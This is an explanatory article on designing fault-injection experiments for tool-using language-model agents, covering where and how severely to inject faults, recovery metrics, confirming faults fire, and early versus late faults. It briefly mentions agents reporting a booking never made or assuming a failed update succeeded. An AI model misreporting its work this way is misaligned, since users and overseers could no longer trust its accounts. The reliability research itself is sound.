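# Choosing When to Inject a Fault, and How Severe to Make It, in Agent Recovery Experiments

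## What a fault-injection experiment on an agent measures

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by calling other programs, known as tools, which might search a database, send an email or charge a credit card. The model sends a request to a tool, receives the result, and generates the next request. One request together with its result is a tool call, and one complete attempt at a task, from the user's instruction to the agent's last message, is a run. Most tests of agents supply tools that work, but in ordinary use services time out, field names change and caches return old prices. Researchers therefore also run fault-injection experiments, in which they deliberately break something during a run and record whether the agent still reaches the goal.

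Experimenters need a way to check whether an agent reached its goal without relying on the agent's own account. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), which tests agents under simulated service failures, defines each task by an instruction in ordinary language, a starting state of the outside systems, a set of tools, and a verifier that compares the final state with the starting state and returns 1 or 0. In its travel tasks, the verifier looks up the reservation and checks that it has the status "confirmed" and the right passenger's name, so an agent that reports a booking it never made scores 0.

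In an invented task of the same kind, a user asks an agent to book a trip from Paris to London for a two-day meeting, with the flight and hotel together under 900 euros. The reference solution, which is the shortest sequence of tool calls that completes the task, has twelve calls.

| Call | Request | Change to an outside system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the traveller's profile | none |
| 2 | Read the meeting dates in the calendar | none |
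| 3 | Search for flights | none |
| 4 | Read the fare and conditions of one flight | none |
| 5 | Search for hotels | none |
| 6 | Read the price and conditions of one hotel | none |
| 7 | Convert the hotel price from pounds to euros | none |
| 8 | Hold a seat on the flight | temporary reservation |
| 9 | Pay for the flight | card charge and ticket |
| 10 | Book the hotel | reservation |
| 11 | Add the trip to the calendar | new entry |
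| 12 | Email the itinerary to the traveller | message sent |

The agent also has a second flight-search tool, which it needs only if the first one fails. The run stops when the agent has used its step budget of twenty calls.

To inject a fault, the experimenter places a layer of code between the agent and these tools. The layer forwards every call until one matches a rule, then returns something other than the true result. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark that works this way. Each task has a profile that names the tool to break and the exact false response, so every model meets the same disturbance. The injection point is the place in the run where the experimenter sets the fault. The fault fires when the run reaches that point, which may never happen. For example, a fault on the currency converter at call 7 never fires if the model does the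 conversion itself. The clean run, used for comparison, is a run of the same task by the same model with no fault.

### Four decisions

The experimenter must choose which call fails. A timeout at call 3 makes the agent repeat one search. A timeout at call 9 may arrive after the airline has charged the card, and a retry can then charge it again. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) describes the same problem with a support ticket. If the agent repeats the update, it may apply it twice, and if it assumes success, it may hide the fact that the update never happened. A late fault also leaves fewer of the twenty calls for repairs.

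The experimenter next chooses how severe the fault is. The flight search can fail once or stay down for the whole run, and the fare at call 4 can be wrong by 5 euros or by 300. Applying several such levels to the same tasks gives a severity scale. The experimenter can also combine faults. A failed flight search plus a wrong exchange rate is a compound fault, and an agent dealing with the failed search may not notice that the rate is wrong.

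Of the four choices, whether the task stays solvable can most easily spoil a result. A fault is recoverable when some permitted sequence of calls within the step budget still reaches the goal. If the first flight search is permanently down, the agent can use the second, but if both are down, no permitted sequence books the trip and any agent would have a recovery rate of zero. Recoverability depends on the other three choices together. For example, the agent can work around a permanent outage at call 3, but the same kind of outage at call 9 makes the task impossible because only one tool takes payment.

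### Kinds of fault

Two distinctions recur in almost every study. They concern what the agent sees and how long the trouble lasts.

- An explicit fault shows the agent an error message: the flight search returns "Gateway Timeout".
- A silent fault returns a well-formed but wrong result with no error message: the hotel costs 120 pounds a night and the tool reports 12.
- A transient fault goes away, so a later retry can work: the second flight search a moment later returns the usual list.
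- A permanent fault lasts for the whole run, so retrying cannot work: every call to the flight search returns "Tool Permanently Removed".

The two distinctions are independent, and Zhu and colleagues cross them to get four conditions. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, under a prompt that warned of possible tool failures. On average, the models recovered from 81.44% of explicit transient faults and 38.12% of explicit permanent ones. They recovered from about 28% of silent transient faults and 18% of silent permanent ones. Recovery here includes cases where the agent rightly gives up. Part of the gap between transient and permanent faults may come from the wording of the error messages. In ToolMaze, explicit transient faults return messages such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable" and explicit permanent ones return messages such as "Feature Discontinued", so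 the text hints at whether a retry is worthwhile.

### Where the method comes from

Engineers injected faults long before there were language-model agents. *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira, 2016) surveys one branch of the practice, in which testers deliberately put software faults into a system to anticipate the worst that faulty software could do. Much of the vocabulary comes from the wider field of dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults. A failure is the event in which a service departs from correct service, an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. When one component fails, its failure is an external fault for any system that relies on it.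 For example, when the airline's service fails by timing out, the timeout is a fault for the agent.

Several of the terms above have older counterparts. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signaled from unsignaled failures, which correspond to explicit and silent faults. They also call a fault dormant until it produces an error, which is close to the idea of firing. But they use "silent failure" for a service that delivers nothing, whereas a silent fault in an agent experiment delivers a wrong answer.

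Fault-injection experiments on agents also descend from tests on live internet services. In *Chaos Engineering*, Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) describe how Netflix runs Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly selected virtual machines in the production system during working hours, when engineers are at hand to respond. In their example of an experiment, engineers pick a small share of users, split them into two groups, and fail every request to the bookmark service for one group only. They then compare how many streams start per second in each group. In an agent experiment, the clean run serves as the untouched group. It allows a closer comparison, because the experimenter can give the same task to the same model with and without the fault, while Netflix has to compare different people.

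Testing a language model agent instead of conventional software changes two things. The first is that the agent has to notice the fault. Conventional systems also detect faults. Avižienis and colleagues divide fault tolerance into error detection and system recovery, and engineers estimate how often detection works. Kraishan's claim in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) that the older tradition measured recovery and not awareness, because conventional software "has no awareness to measure", is therefore a little too strong. But a conventional detector follows a rule someone wrote, while an agent detects a fault by interpreting a result, and the experimenter can see that detection only in what the agent writes or does next.

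Kraishan therefore scored whether the agent noticed a fault separately from whether it recovered. A second language model looked at one tool call, its result and the agent's next words, without being told whether a fault was present, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a human's in 85.9% of the 92 trials that both had coded. Across six models (paired versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3), agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit fault and 58.8% of trials with a silent one. They also did so in 26.8% of clean runs, where no fault had been injected, so the 58.8% should be compared with that fairly high baseline.

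The other change is that runs vary even without a fault. A model that samples its words can book the trip in one run and miss the budget in the next. In Kraishan's experiment, two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

### Three measures

Suppose an experimenter has 100 tasks like the London trip and runs each one twice with the same agent, once clean and once with a fault that fires every time. The agent completes 80 tasks in the clean runs, 44 in the runs with the fault, and 40 in both.

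| | Succeeds under fault | Fails under fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run succeeds | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Clean run fails | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

Three measures can be computed from four counts: the number of paired tasks (N), the clean successes (C), the successes under fault (F), and the tasks on which both runs succeed (B).

- Success under fault = F / N = 44 / 100 = 44%
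- Drop from the clean run = C / N − F / N = 80% − 44% = 36 percentage points
- Conditional recovery rate = B / C = 40 / 80 = 50%

Success under fault is the plain recovery rate, the share of runs that still reach the goal after the fault fires. It suits an operator who wants to know how many trips will get booked on a day when the airline's system misbehaves. It is a poor measure of the agent's skill at recovering, because it also counts tasks the agent would have failed without the fault. A weaker agent that completes 44 of 100 tasks without the fault, and the same 44 with it, also has a 44% recovery rate, even though it lost no tasks to the fault.

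The drop distinguishes these two agents, at 36 points against zero, and is the natural measure of the fault's effect. But it cannot exceed the agent's score without the fault. An agent that completes 20 tasks without the fault and none with it drops by only 20 points, which looks milder than 36 even though the fault made it fail every task it could otherwise complete.

The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Zhu and colleagues found that, with a standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.00% of tasks without faults and 49.00% with explicit transient faults, while Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, completed 42.00% and 42.25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the higher success rate under fault by almost seven points, but its rate fell by 28 points from its fault-free level, while the Qwen model's did not fall. Someone choosing a model for a booking service would want to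 compare success under fault, while someone studying how models cope with errors would start with the drop.

The conditional recovery rate is the share of tasks completed in the paired clean run that the agent also completes when the fault is injected. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) defined it for agents under the name conditional recovery success rate. The invented agent scores 50%. The agent that lost all of its 20 tasks scores 0%, and the one that kept all of its 44 scores 100%, as one would expect.

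The recovery rate has to be computed from the paired runs. Dividing the 44 successes with the fault by the 80 without it gives 55%, which is too high because the 44 include four tasks that the clean run failed. Those four successes probably come more from run-to-run variation than from the fault, though an error message might occasionally prompt the agent to recheck its work. The drop of 36 successes counts them as gains, since it equals the 40 tasks lost minus the 4 gained.

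Conditioning on success in a clean run has two drawbacks. A single clean run is a rough test of what an agent can do, and some of the 40 lost tasks might have failed on a second clean run too. The denominator also changes with the agent. If one model completes 80 tasks cleanly and another completes 50, their conditional rates describe different sets of tasks, and the 50 are likely to be easier. A fair comparison between models would use only the tasks that both completed, which makes the sample smaller.

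Studies also use the word "recovery" in ways these formulas don't capture. Zhu and colleagues count an agent as recovered if it clears a transient fault by retrying, switches to another path, or sensibly abandons an unsolvable task, whether or not it finishes the rest. If an agent met a dead payment tool at call 9 and told the traveller, Zhu's group would count it as recovered, but Gupta's verifier would mark it as a failure. Gupta also reports recoveries per fault rather than per run. In tests mainly on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a simple agent that loops between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults, or 80.9%. Kraishan counts a run as recovered only if its final state exactly matches that of the same model's clean run. This removes baseline skill from the score, but it also means that if the clean run booked the wrong hotel, the run with a fault must book the same wrong hotel to count.

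## Setting the injection point and confirming that the fault fires

In the invented experiment with 100 tasks, the fault fired in every run. Experimenters cannot assume this will happen, because the model chooses its own calls. They need a rule, set before the runs, that picks a sensible injection point in each one, and a record of which runs the fault reached.

### Step, tool or chance

Researchers place faults in three main ways. They can set the fault at a step number or a fraction of the run, such as the sixth call. They can set it on a named tool from the reference solution, such as the payment tool. Or they can give every call the same small probability of failing, called the per-call fault rate.

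| Placement | Same in every run | Varies between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Step number or fraction | How far the agent has got | Which tool fails, and what the agent is doing at the time |
| Named tool | Which tool fails, and its part in the task | The step number, and whether the fault fires at all |
| Per-call rate | The chance that any one call fails | How many faults occur, where they fall, and how many runs they reach |

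A fault at call 6 leaves every agent with fourteen of its twenty calls, but what the agent loses depends on its earlier calls. An agent that follows the reference solution loses the price of a hotel, while an agent that has searched for flights twice loses the whole list of hotels.

Setting the injection point as a fraction of the run has a further problem, because nobody knows a run's length until it ends. Experimenters have to use something they know in advance, such as the number of messages the user will send. In *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host*, Jia, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran 200 tasks in which a scripted user gives several instructions in turn, and killed the program that runs the tools at the first tool call after the second instruction. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model, the kill happened in 197 of the 200 tasks, since any tool call after that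 instruction would trigger it. With a second model, mimo-v2.5-pro, the number of kills differed between the three system designs they compared, so they kept the results for all tasks separate from the results for runs in which the kill happened.

Clock time is a worse guide to the injection point than the step number. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) contrasts a kill set by a timer, roughly two seconds into a step, with a kill tied to a named point in the program. The timed kill interrupts whatever the program is doing at that moment, while the kill at a named point tests a specific claim about recovery. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also treats a trial as invalid, not as a successful recovery, if the step finishes normally before the kill lands.

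Placing the fault on a named tool determines what the agent loses. A fault on the payment tool disrupts the payment whether the agent attempts it at call 9 or call 13. However, the agent may never call the tool. Choosing the tool from the reference solution makes a call likely, but the agent may take another route that doesn't use it, and then the fault never fires.

### What a per-call rate mixes together

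Suppose each call fails independently with probability p. A run of n calls then escapes every fault with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one fault is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.2 this gives:

| Calls in the run | At least one fault | Two or more faults | Average number of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 26% | 1.0 |
| 12 | 93% | 73% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 99% | 93% | 4.0 |

The same rate also makes the first fault likely to come early in long runs. In a run of 20 calls, the chance of a fault in the first five is 67%, and the chance of any fault is 99%, so about 68% of runs with a fault have their first one in the first quarter. A single fault placed uniformly at random would land there 25% of the time.

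If an agent recovers less often on 20-call tasks than on 5-call tasks, the experimenter can't tell why. The longer tasks may be harder, but they also contain four times as many faults, and most of them have their first fault early, which may itself affect recovery. Lowering the per-call fault rate for longer tasks helps somewhat. At 5.4%, a 20-call run has the same 67% chance of a fault as the 5-call run, with about 1.1 faults on average and only 36% of first faults in the first quarter. But the experimenter has to guess the length of the run beforehand, and the agent can change it by retrying, since each retry is another call that could trigger a fault.

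Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, varied severity by raising the per-call fault rate from 0 to 0.5 on 100 synthetic tasks. They note that tasks with more steps are more likely to meet a fault. To make the draws repeatable, they seed the random-number generator from the task, the recovery method under test, the trial, the recovery attempt, the step and the rate. They describe the fault schedules as matched across methods. But if the seed depends on the method, as described, two methods would ordinarily draw different faults on the same task, and the schedules would match only on average.

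An agent's behaviour affects how many faults it receives, even when chance decides only the kind of fault. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes an injection layer for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside programs. At the first tool call of a run, the layer draws one of 18 combinations of failure type and duration, with weights based on problem reports from public software projects. Permanent faults have 91% of the weight and, once drawn, disturb every later call.

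The runs used two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, inside three agent frameworks, which are the programs that pass messages between model and tools. Runs with permanently wrong output averaged 7.5 fired faults, against 4.2 for runs with permanent error messages, probably because wrong output looks like success and agents kept calling the tools. As a result, permanently wrong output had 12.5% of the weight in the draw but made up 28.9% of the faults that fired. The weights alone were therefore a poor guide to the faults agents encountered. Faults per run also varied by framework, at 8.6 in one and 2.3 and 1.8 in the other two.

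### Half the user's messages is not half the run

Kraishan's injection layer inserts one fault per run, on the first eligible tool call at or after step ⌊T/2⌋, which is half the number of user messages, T, rounded down. The typical task had five user messages, so the target was step 2. But one message can require several calls, and the reference solutions had a median of seven calls, so the rule placed faults earlier than the middle of the run. In the published firing data, the median firing step was 3, and 42.1% of faults fired at step 1 or 2.

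Which calls are eligible depends on the fault. A timeout or a corrupted value can affect any call, but a missing tool or a renamed parameter affects only one particular tool, so the fault fires only when the agent calls that tool. Kraishan chose the tool from the reference solution.

| Fault | Median firing step | Share of runs in which it fired | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 2 | 99% | 59.6% |
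| Corrupted value | 2 | 97% | 60.4% |
| Missing tool | 5 | 71% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 5 | 74% | 59.2% |

The type of fault and its timing are therefore confounded, so a plain comparison can't separate their effects. Agents recovered from a missing tool much less often than from a timeout, but they also met the missing tool three steps later. The renamed parameter gives a partial check. It fired at the same median step as the missing tool, also on a particular tool, and agents recovered from it about as often as from a timeout. Late timing alone therefore probably doesn't explain the low recovery rate from the missing tool. The comparison between timeouts and corrupted values is cleaner because both fired at a median of step 2 and in nearly every run.

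Before collecting any data, Kraishan ran a self-test of the layer on every task. It confirmed that:

- the clean condition never produces a fault;
- each fault type fires exactly once, at or after its target step;
- corruption changes the returned value but keeps its type and leaves the outside system untouched, apart from a few cases where the true result was empty and the layer returned a placeholder string;
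- the same inputs produce the same fault behaviour each time.

This kind of self-test catches mistakes in the experimenter's own code, such as a fault that fires twice or leaks into the clean runs. It can't show whether a model will call the tool. The missing-tool and renamed-parameter faults passed the self-test but failed to fire in more than a quarter of their runs.

### Making the fault fire on any path

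Zhu and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for placing faults at random. Many tasks in their benchmark, ToolMaze, offer several tools that do the same job. To deal with these alternative routes, ToolMaze attaches the fault to the whole group of interchangeable tools. When the agent calls any tool in the group, the layer assigns the fault to that tool and switches off further faults in the group.

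In the London trip, the two flight-search tools would form such a group. If the experimenter put the fault on the first tool only, an agent that started with the second would not be affected by it. The group rule instead breaks whichever tool the agent tries first and leaves the other working. The agent then always faces the same situation, with its chosen search tool broken and a substitute available, though the broken tool may differ between runs.

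ToolMaze applies the rule once per task in its simpler multi-path tasks. In its most complex tasks, it applies the rule separately to each parallel branch, so a run can encounter one fault per branch. The step at which a fault fires still varies, and an agent that stops before reaching the group, or completes the task without using any tool, never encounters the fault. Zhu et al. therefore compute the recovery rate only over runs that encountered the fault.

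### Keeping the steps before the fault identical

A fault that fires at the right place may still strike two runs that were already different. If the clean run picked a cheap hotel and the run with the fault picked an expensive one before anything went wrong, the fault did not cause that difference. Record-and-replay removes much of this variation. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, describe a tool that works as follows:

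1. The agent does the task with its real tools, and AgentCheck stores each response under the tool's name, the arguments and the call index.
2. The agent does the task again. When it makes a call that matches a stored one, AgentCheck returns the stored response instead of contacting the tool.
3. At the injection point, which the experimenter sets as a tool and a call index (for example, the first call to the flight search), AgentCheck alters the stored response to create the fault.
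4. When the agent departs from the recorded run and makes a call with no stored response, AgentCheck forwards it to the real tool.

All tool responses before the fault are then the same in both runs. But the model generates its output again in each run and may make a different request before the fault arrives. Mazumder and Lia reduced this risk by setting the sampling temperature to 0, which makes the model pick its most probable next word. When they repeated 36 of their 120 scenarios, they got the same pass or fail result every time. They conclude that any difference between two runs comes from the fault, which is a little strong, since perfect agreement on 36 scenarios is compatible with a true mismatch rate of several percent. Their check is also weak evidence about experiments at temperature 1, which both Kraishan and Zhu's group used.

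A stricter version also checks the model's side of the exchange. *ControlScope* (2026), which tests agents that revise their own workflows, requires the arguments of each call and everything the agent observes, except clock readings, to match the recorded run before the experimenter intervenes. An experimenter could also save the whole conversation up to the injection point and let the model generate only from there. This would guarantee that the fault fires, provided that the saved run reached that point, but it would also tie the result to one history, so a fair estimate would need several saved runs per task.

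Replay is awkward for tasks that change external systems. In the London trip, the clean run has already bought the ticket, so when the replayed agent departs from the recording and calls the real airline, it finds a booking that it may not have made yet in its own run. Mazumder and Lia therefore intend live comparisons for tools that only read data, or for isolated copies of the real systems.

### Recording that the fault fired

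The injection layer has to keep its own log of when faults fire, because an agent can fail for other reasons or succeed because the fault never fired. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, did this for AgentChaosBench, a collection of 275 recorded runs for testing whether a program can diagnose what went wrong. Their layer triggers a fault on a given input at a given call index. When the fault fires, the layer writes its type and location to a file kept separate from the recording that the diagnostic program receives.

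They then compared each of the 250 fault-injected runs with the clean run of the same input to check for the mark that the fault should leave. A fault that forces a loop, for example, had to produce at least three calls to the same tool with the same input. When the mark was missing, they repaired the injection mechanism instead of discarding the run, so every planned case stayed in the collection.

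The audit also found faults that fired without showing clearly in the timings. A delay of about 15 seconds added to a tool call lengthened it by a median of 15.0 seconds. The same delay added to a message between two agents changed the measured time by anywhere from −3 to +26 seconds, because the receiving agent's own working time varied so much. The log records that the fault fired in both cases.

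After a fault fires, the agent may also have more or less chance to discover it. Suppose the hotel tool reports 12 pounds a night instead of 120. One agent checks the price again before booking and sees the true figure. Another sees it only on the confirmation, after booking. A third never sees it. *SSCBench* (2026), a benchmark concerned with how much fault-injection tests can prove, notes that two runs can contain the same fault and end the same way even though the agents had different information by then. A useful log therefore also keeps the later tool responses.

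### Runs in which the fault never fired

In the earlier example, the agent completed 80 of 100 tasks without a fault and 44 with one. Suppose the fault is on a particular tool, and the agent never calls that tool in 30 of the faulted runs and succeeds in 24 of those 30.

| | Succeeds | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault fired | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Fault never fired | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

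The agent recovered in 20 of the 70 runs where the fault occurred, or 29%. Dividing all successes by all runs gives 44%, but this wrongly counts the 24 successes in the second row as recoveries, even though nothing went wrong in those runs.

If a fault fires in a share f of runs, the success rate over all runs is f × R + (1 − f) × S, where R is the recovery rate in runs where the fault fires and S is the success rate in the other runs. A difference in firing rates can therefore make one of two equally hard faults look easier. Suppose both faults have R = 29% and S = 80%, but one fires in 71% of runs and the other in 97%, the lowest and second-highest rates in Kraishan's experiment. Their success rates over all runs are then 44% and 31%.

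Kraishan avoided this by dropping every run in which the fault did not fire. He kept 1,694 of his 1,920 runs, including the clean ones. Of the 226 he dropped, 211 came from the missing-tool and renamed-parameter faults.

Dropping the runs in which the fault never fires introduces a different error, selection bias, because the agent's own behaviour decides which runs remain. The bias can go in either direction. If the fault sits on the payment tool at call 9, the runs that never reach it include those in which the agent got lost earlier, so removing them leaves the better runs and makes the agent look good at recovering. If the fault sits on the currency converter, the runs that avoid it may be those in which the model converted the amount correctly itself, so removing them may leave the weaker runs. Kraishan lists this as a limitation, noting that the analysed runs for these two faults are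 those in which the agent's choices happened to meet the fault.

Iannillo and colleagues found that including runs in which no fault fired made the measured effect of faults smaller. No fault fired in 55 of their 450 runs with the fault layer active. In 26 of these, the layer had selected an intermittent fault that never fired. In the other 29, the agent made no tool call, often because it answered from memory. In one of those 29, the agent did every unit conversion without the tool and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Over all 450 runs, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a loss of 60%. Without the 55 runs in which no fault fired, it fell from 8.15 to 2.72, a loss of 67%.

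The unfired runs make a poor comparison group because their tasks and settings score differently from the rest even without faults. Their paired clean runs averaged 7.61, against 8.15 for the others. With the layer active, the average fell to 6.93, although no fault reached them. Part of this drop is probably selection again. Many of these runs counted as unfired because the agent made no tool call, and it may well have made one in the paired clean run.

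To correct for unfired runs without dropping any, one can divide the average effect over all runs by the share of runs in which the fault fired. A fault that never fires cannot change a run, so the average effect must come entirely from the fired runs. In the invented example, success drops by 36 points over all 100 runs, from 80% to 44%. Dividing by the firing share of 0.70 gives a drop of 51 points among fired runs. Statisticians use the same correction for drug trials in which some patients never take the drug. For Iannillo's scores, dividing the average loss of 4.85 points by the firing share of 0.88 gives about 5.5 points, close to the 5.4 points found by comparing the fired runs directly with their clean partners.

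The correction estimates the average effect on runs that would meet the fault, but those runs can still differ between models. A model that rarely uses the currency converter will meet a fault there on only a few tasks, perhaps the ones with awkward amounts, while another model meets it on all of them. Experimenters comparing models therefore do better to raise the firing rate beforehand, with a group rule or a replayed start, and to report it next to each recovery rate.

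## Comparing early faults with late faults

One common expectation is that early faults do the most damage because later work builds on them. If the flight search at call 3 of the London trip returns flights for the wrong day, the agent goes on to read the wrong fare, buy the wrong ticket and email the wrong itinerary. An opposing expectation, also common, is that late faults do the most damage because they leave little room to correct the error. A wrong result at call 10 affects only the calendar entry and the email, but only two more results could reveal it.

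Studies of early and late faults measure different things. Some insert an error at a chosen point and let the model continue, which shows the error's effect. Others examine errors that agents made on their own, which tend to occur where the task is hard. Still others ask a second program to find the error in a finished run, which tests diagnosis rather than recovery.

### Errors inserted into written reasoning

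The largest late-fault effect comes from grade-school math word problems. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) took correct step-by-step solutions to problems from the GSM8K dataset, introduced an error into one step, and let Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, continue from there. A numeric error changed one number slightly, and an operator error replaced, for example, a plus with a minus.

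| Error | Steps in the solution | Spoiled step | Accuracy without the error | Accuracy with it | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 4 | 2 | 95.75% | 81.11% | 14.64 |
| Numeric | 4 | 3 | 95.75% | 66.19% | 29.56 |
| Numeric | 4 | 4 | 95.75% | 44.06% | 51.69 |
| Operator | 2 | 2 | 98.85% | 54.88% | 43.97 |
| Operator | 3 | 2 | 96.19% | 78.28% | 17.91 |
| Operator | 3 | 3 | 96.19% | 39.41% | 56.78 |

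Zhang's group call this pattern late-stage fragility. They attribute it to "semantic commitment", meaning that a model's output becomes increasingly tied to the text it has already produced. A simpler explanation also fits their numbers. After an error in the last step, the model has little left to write except the answer, so it has few opportunities to correct the error, however committed it is to its earlier text. An operator error at step 2 lowered the score by 43.97 points when step 2 was the last step, and by 17.91 when one more step followed. Across the table, the drop was 44 to 57 points with no step after the error, 18 to 30 with one, and 15 with two.

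The exact numbers are also uncertain. The paper's appendix gives numeric-error drops of 59.92, 60.47 and 61.70 points at steps 2, 3 and 4. Later errors reduce accuracy more in both sets of figures, but in the appendix figures, position hardly matters for numeric errors. The baselines look odd. If the group inserted errors only into solutions that were already correct, accuracy without the error should be close to 100%, and the drops for four-step problems may be about four points too small. The group's own correction method, which checks late steps more strictly than early ones, gives the pattern some indirect support. When they made it check all steps equally, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K fell from 86.9% to 84.3%.

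*Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The researchers added wrong steps either before or after a correct chain of clinical reasoning. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, chains with a wrong ending scored 0.477 and chains with a wrong beginning scored 0.540. But no model continued after the inserted steps. The researchers edited finished texts and a judging model scored them, so the gap measures how a judge reacts to a bad ending. They suggest that judges may give more weight to what they read last.

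The gap is also smaller than it looks, because the last stage of the scoring is a steep S-shaped function. For a single text, moving from 0.477 to 0.540 takes a change of only about 0.025 in the underlying score, which runs from −1 to 1. The same study also compared pairs of chains that were identical except that one had an extra step. The extra step raised the score most near the start of the chain, at step 2, where the average increase was 0.261 and the effect also varied most.

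### Faults moved through a tool-using run

A school arithmetic problem contains every number the model needs, so the model can correct a slip by recomputing. An agent that received a wrong price has to make another tool call to find the right one, so results from written reasoning may not carry over to agents.

As of October 2026, few published experiments directly vary the position of a fault in a tool-using run. Kraishan's data can't isolate the effect of position, because the faults that fired late in his runs were of different types from those that fired early. The most direct test comes from *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents under disturbances it calls noise. It divided the run into early, middle and late stages and compared the effect of noise in each, using models from the Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and LongCat families. For most of the models, noise in the middle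 stage reduced performance significantly more than noise in the early or late stage.

Neither expectation predicts that agents are more sensitive to faults in the middle of a run. The researchers suggest that an agent is cautious early on because it knows little about its environment, and that late in the run it has few choices left to get wrong. In the middle, they suggest, it acts decisively on the information it has gathered and is more likely to accept a disturbance as fact. They conclude that this sensitivity is probably inherent to how agents carry out tasks.

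This is plausible, but the stages also involve different work. In the London trip, calls 1 to 4 are lookups and calls 9 to 12 buy, book and report. The middle calls include the hotel price and the currency conversion, where a wrong number can easily push the trip over the 900-euro limit without any visible sign. Middle faults might do the most damage in a task like this because of the tools they affect.

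### Errors agents made themselves

Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, studied agents that operate an Android phone by reading the screen and tapping. They collected 312 recorded runs in which an agent had gone wrong and used a language model to mark the first error in each. On runs that people had also marked, the model was right about 90.8% of the steps it flagged. The researchers then restored the phone and the history to a chosen moment and let 18 agents continue from there. Nothing in the history indicated to the new agent that it contained a mistake or that another agent had made it.

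Lim and colleagues compared two remedies. Rewinding returns the agent to the moment just before the error, and its gain is the success rate from that moment minus the success rate from just after the error. The other remedy, which they call "injection", leaves the error in place and inserts a helpful action, so it is almost the opposite of fault injection. To measure its gain, they took one action from a continuation that eventually succeeded and another from one that eventually failed, and compared the success rates after each. Because this compares a good next action with a bad one, it does not show how much the good action helps compared with no intervention.

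| Steps before the error | Runs | Gain from rewinding (points) | Gain from a supplied action (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 116 | +8.76 | −1.01 |
| 4 to 6 | 100 | +7.67 | +7.55 |
| 7 or more | 96 | +3.41 | +5.86 |

Rewinding helped most after early errors, while a supplied action helped mainly after later ones. Lim and colleagues reason that a second attempt takes little work and is effective early on, while an agent with a long history mostly needs the one action that gets it back on track. The gain from a supplied action minus the gain from rewinding rises by 12.22 points from the earliest errors to the latest (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 20.8), and it rises for 17 of the 18 agents.

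The gain from rewinding also measures the damage done by the error, since it compares the success of agents that continue from before the error with that of agents that continue from after it. By that measure, early errors did more than twice as much damage as late ones, the reverse of the arithmetic result. But the confidence interval is for the combined difference, not for the fall in the rewinding gain alone. The gain after a late error could also be small because agents that took over late rarely finished, even without the error. Each continuing agent received only the steps left in the original budget, so those that took over late had fewer steps whether they started before or after the error.

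Counting steps from the start can also mislabel an error as late. When Lim and colleagues split the runs by length, the 12-point contrast was 21.03 points in runs of up to 10 steps, 18.38 in runs of 11 to 16, and 3.29 in runs of 17 or more. The interval for the longest runs, −9.9 to +18.0, is compatible with no effect. An error at step 7 is near the end of a ten-step run but less than halfway through a long one. The contrast may therefore depend more on how much of the run is left than on how much has passed, as the arithmetic results also suggest.

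Early and late errors may also differ in type. On a smaller set of human-annotated runs, agents with built-in planning and checking routines recovered from 68.6% of the errors made by Gemini Flash 3.0, but from only 16.7% of those made by Qwen3-VL-2B. Lim and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the type of mistake. After a mis-tap, the plan is still sound and the agent can redo the tap, but after taking a wrong route, the agent has to realise that its plan is bad. If bad plans tend to come early and mis-taps late, position would appear to matter even if it had no effect of its own.

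*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the work an agent does before an error is worth keeping. The agent, EvoCUA-32B, retried desktop tasks it had failed, starting from the beginning, the step just before the error, a random earlier step, or a step that a language model recommended. Every starting point after the beginning gave a higher success rate than a full restart, and the advantage was largest when the agent had few attempts. The earlier steps were evidently worth keeping, so an agent that can undo a late error keeps a lot of finished work.

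Failed runs alone can't show which errors are harder to recover from, because they leave out the runs in which the agent recovered. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) examined 50 failed runs and found 381 errors, 50 of which had caused the failures. Agents later repaired 205 of the other 331, or 61.9%. In a larger collection of 486 failed runs, the error that caused the failure often came in the middle or later part of the run. Qi and colleagues attribute this to agents gathering information first and making their important decisions afterwards. But agents also have more time to repair early errors, so fewer of those errors may have gone on to cause a failure.

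### Errors an auditor has to find

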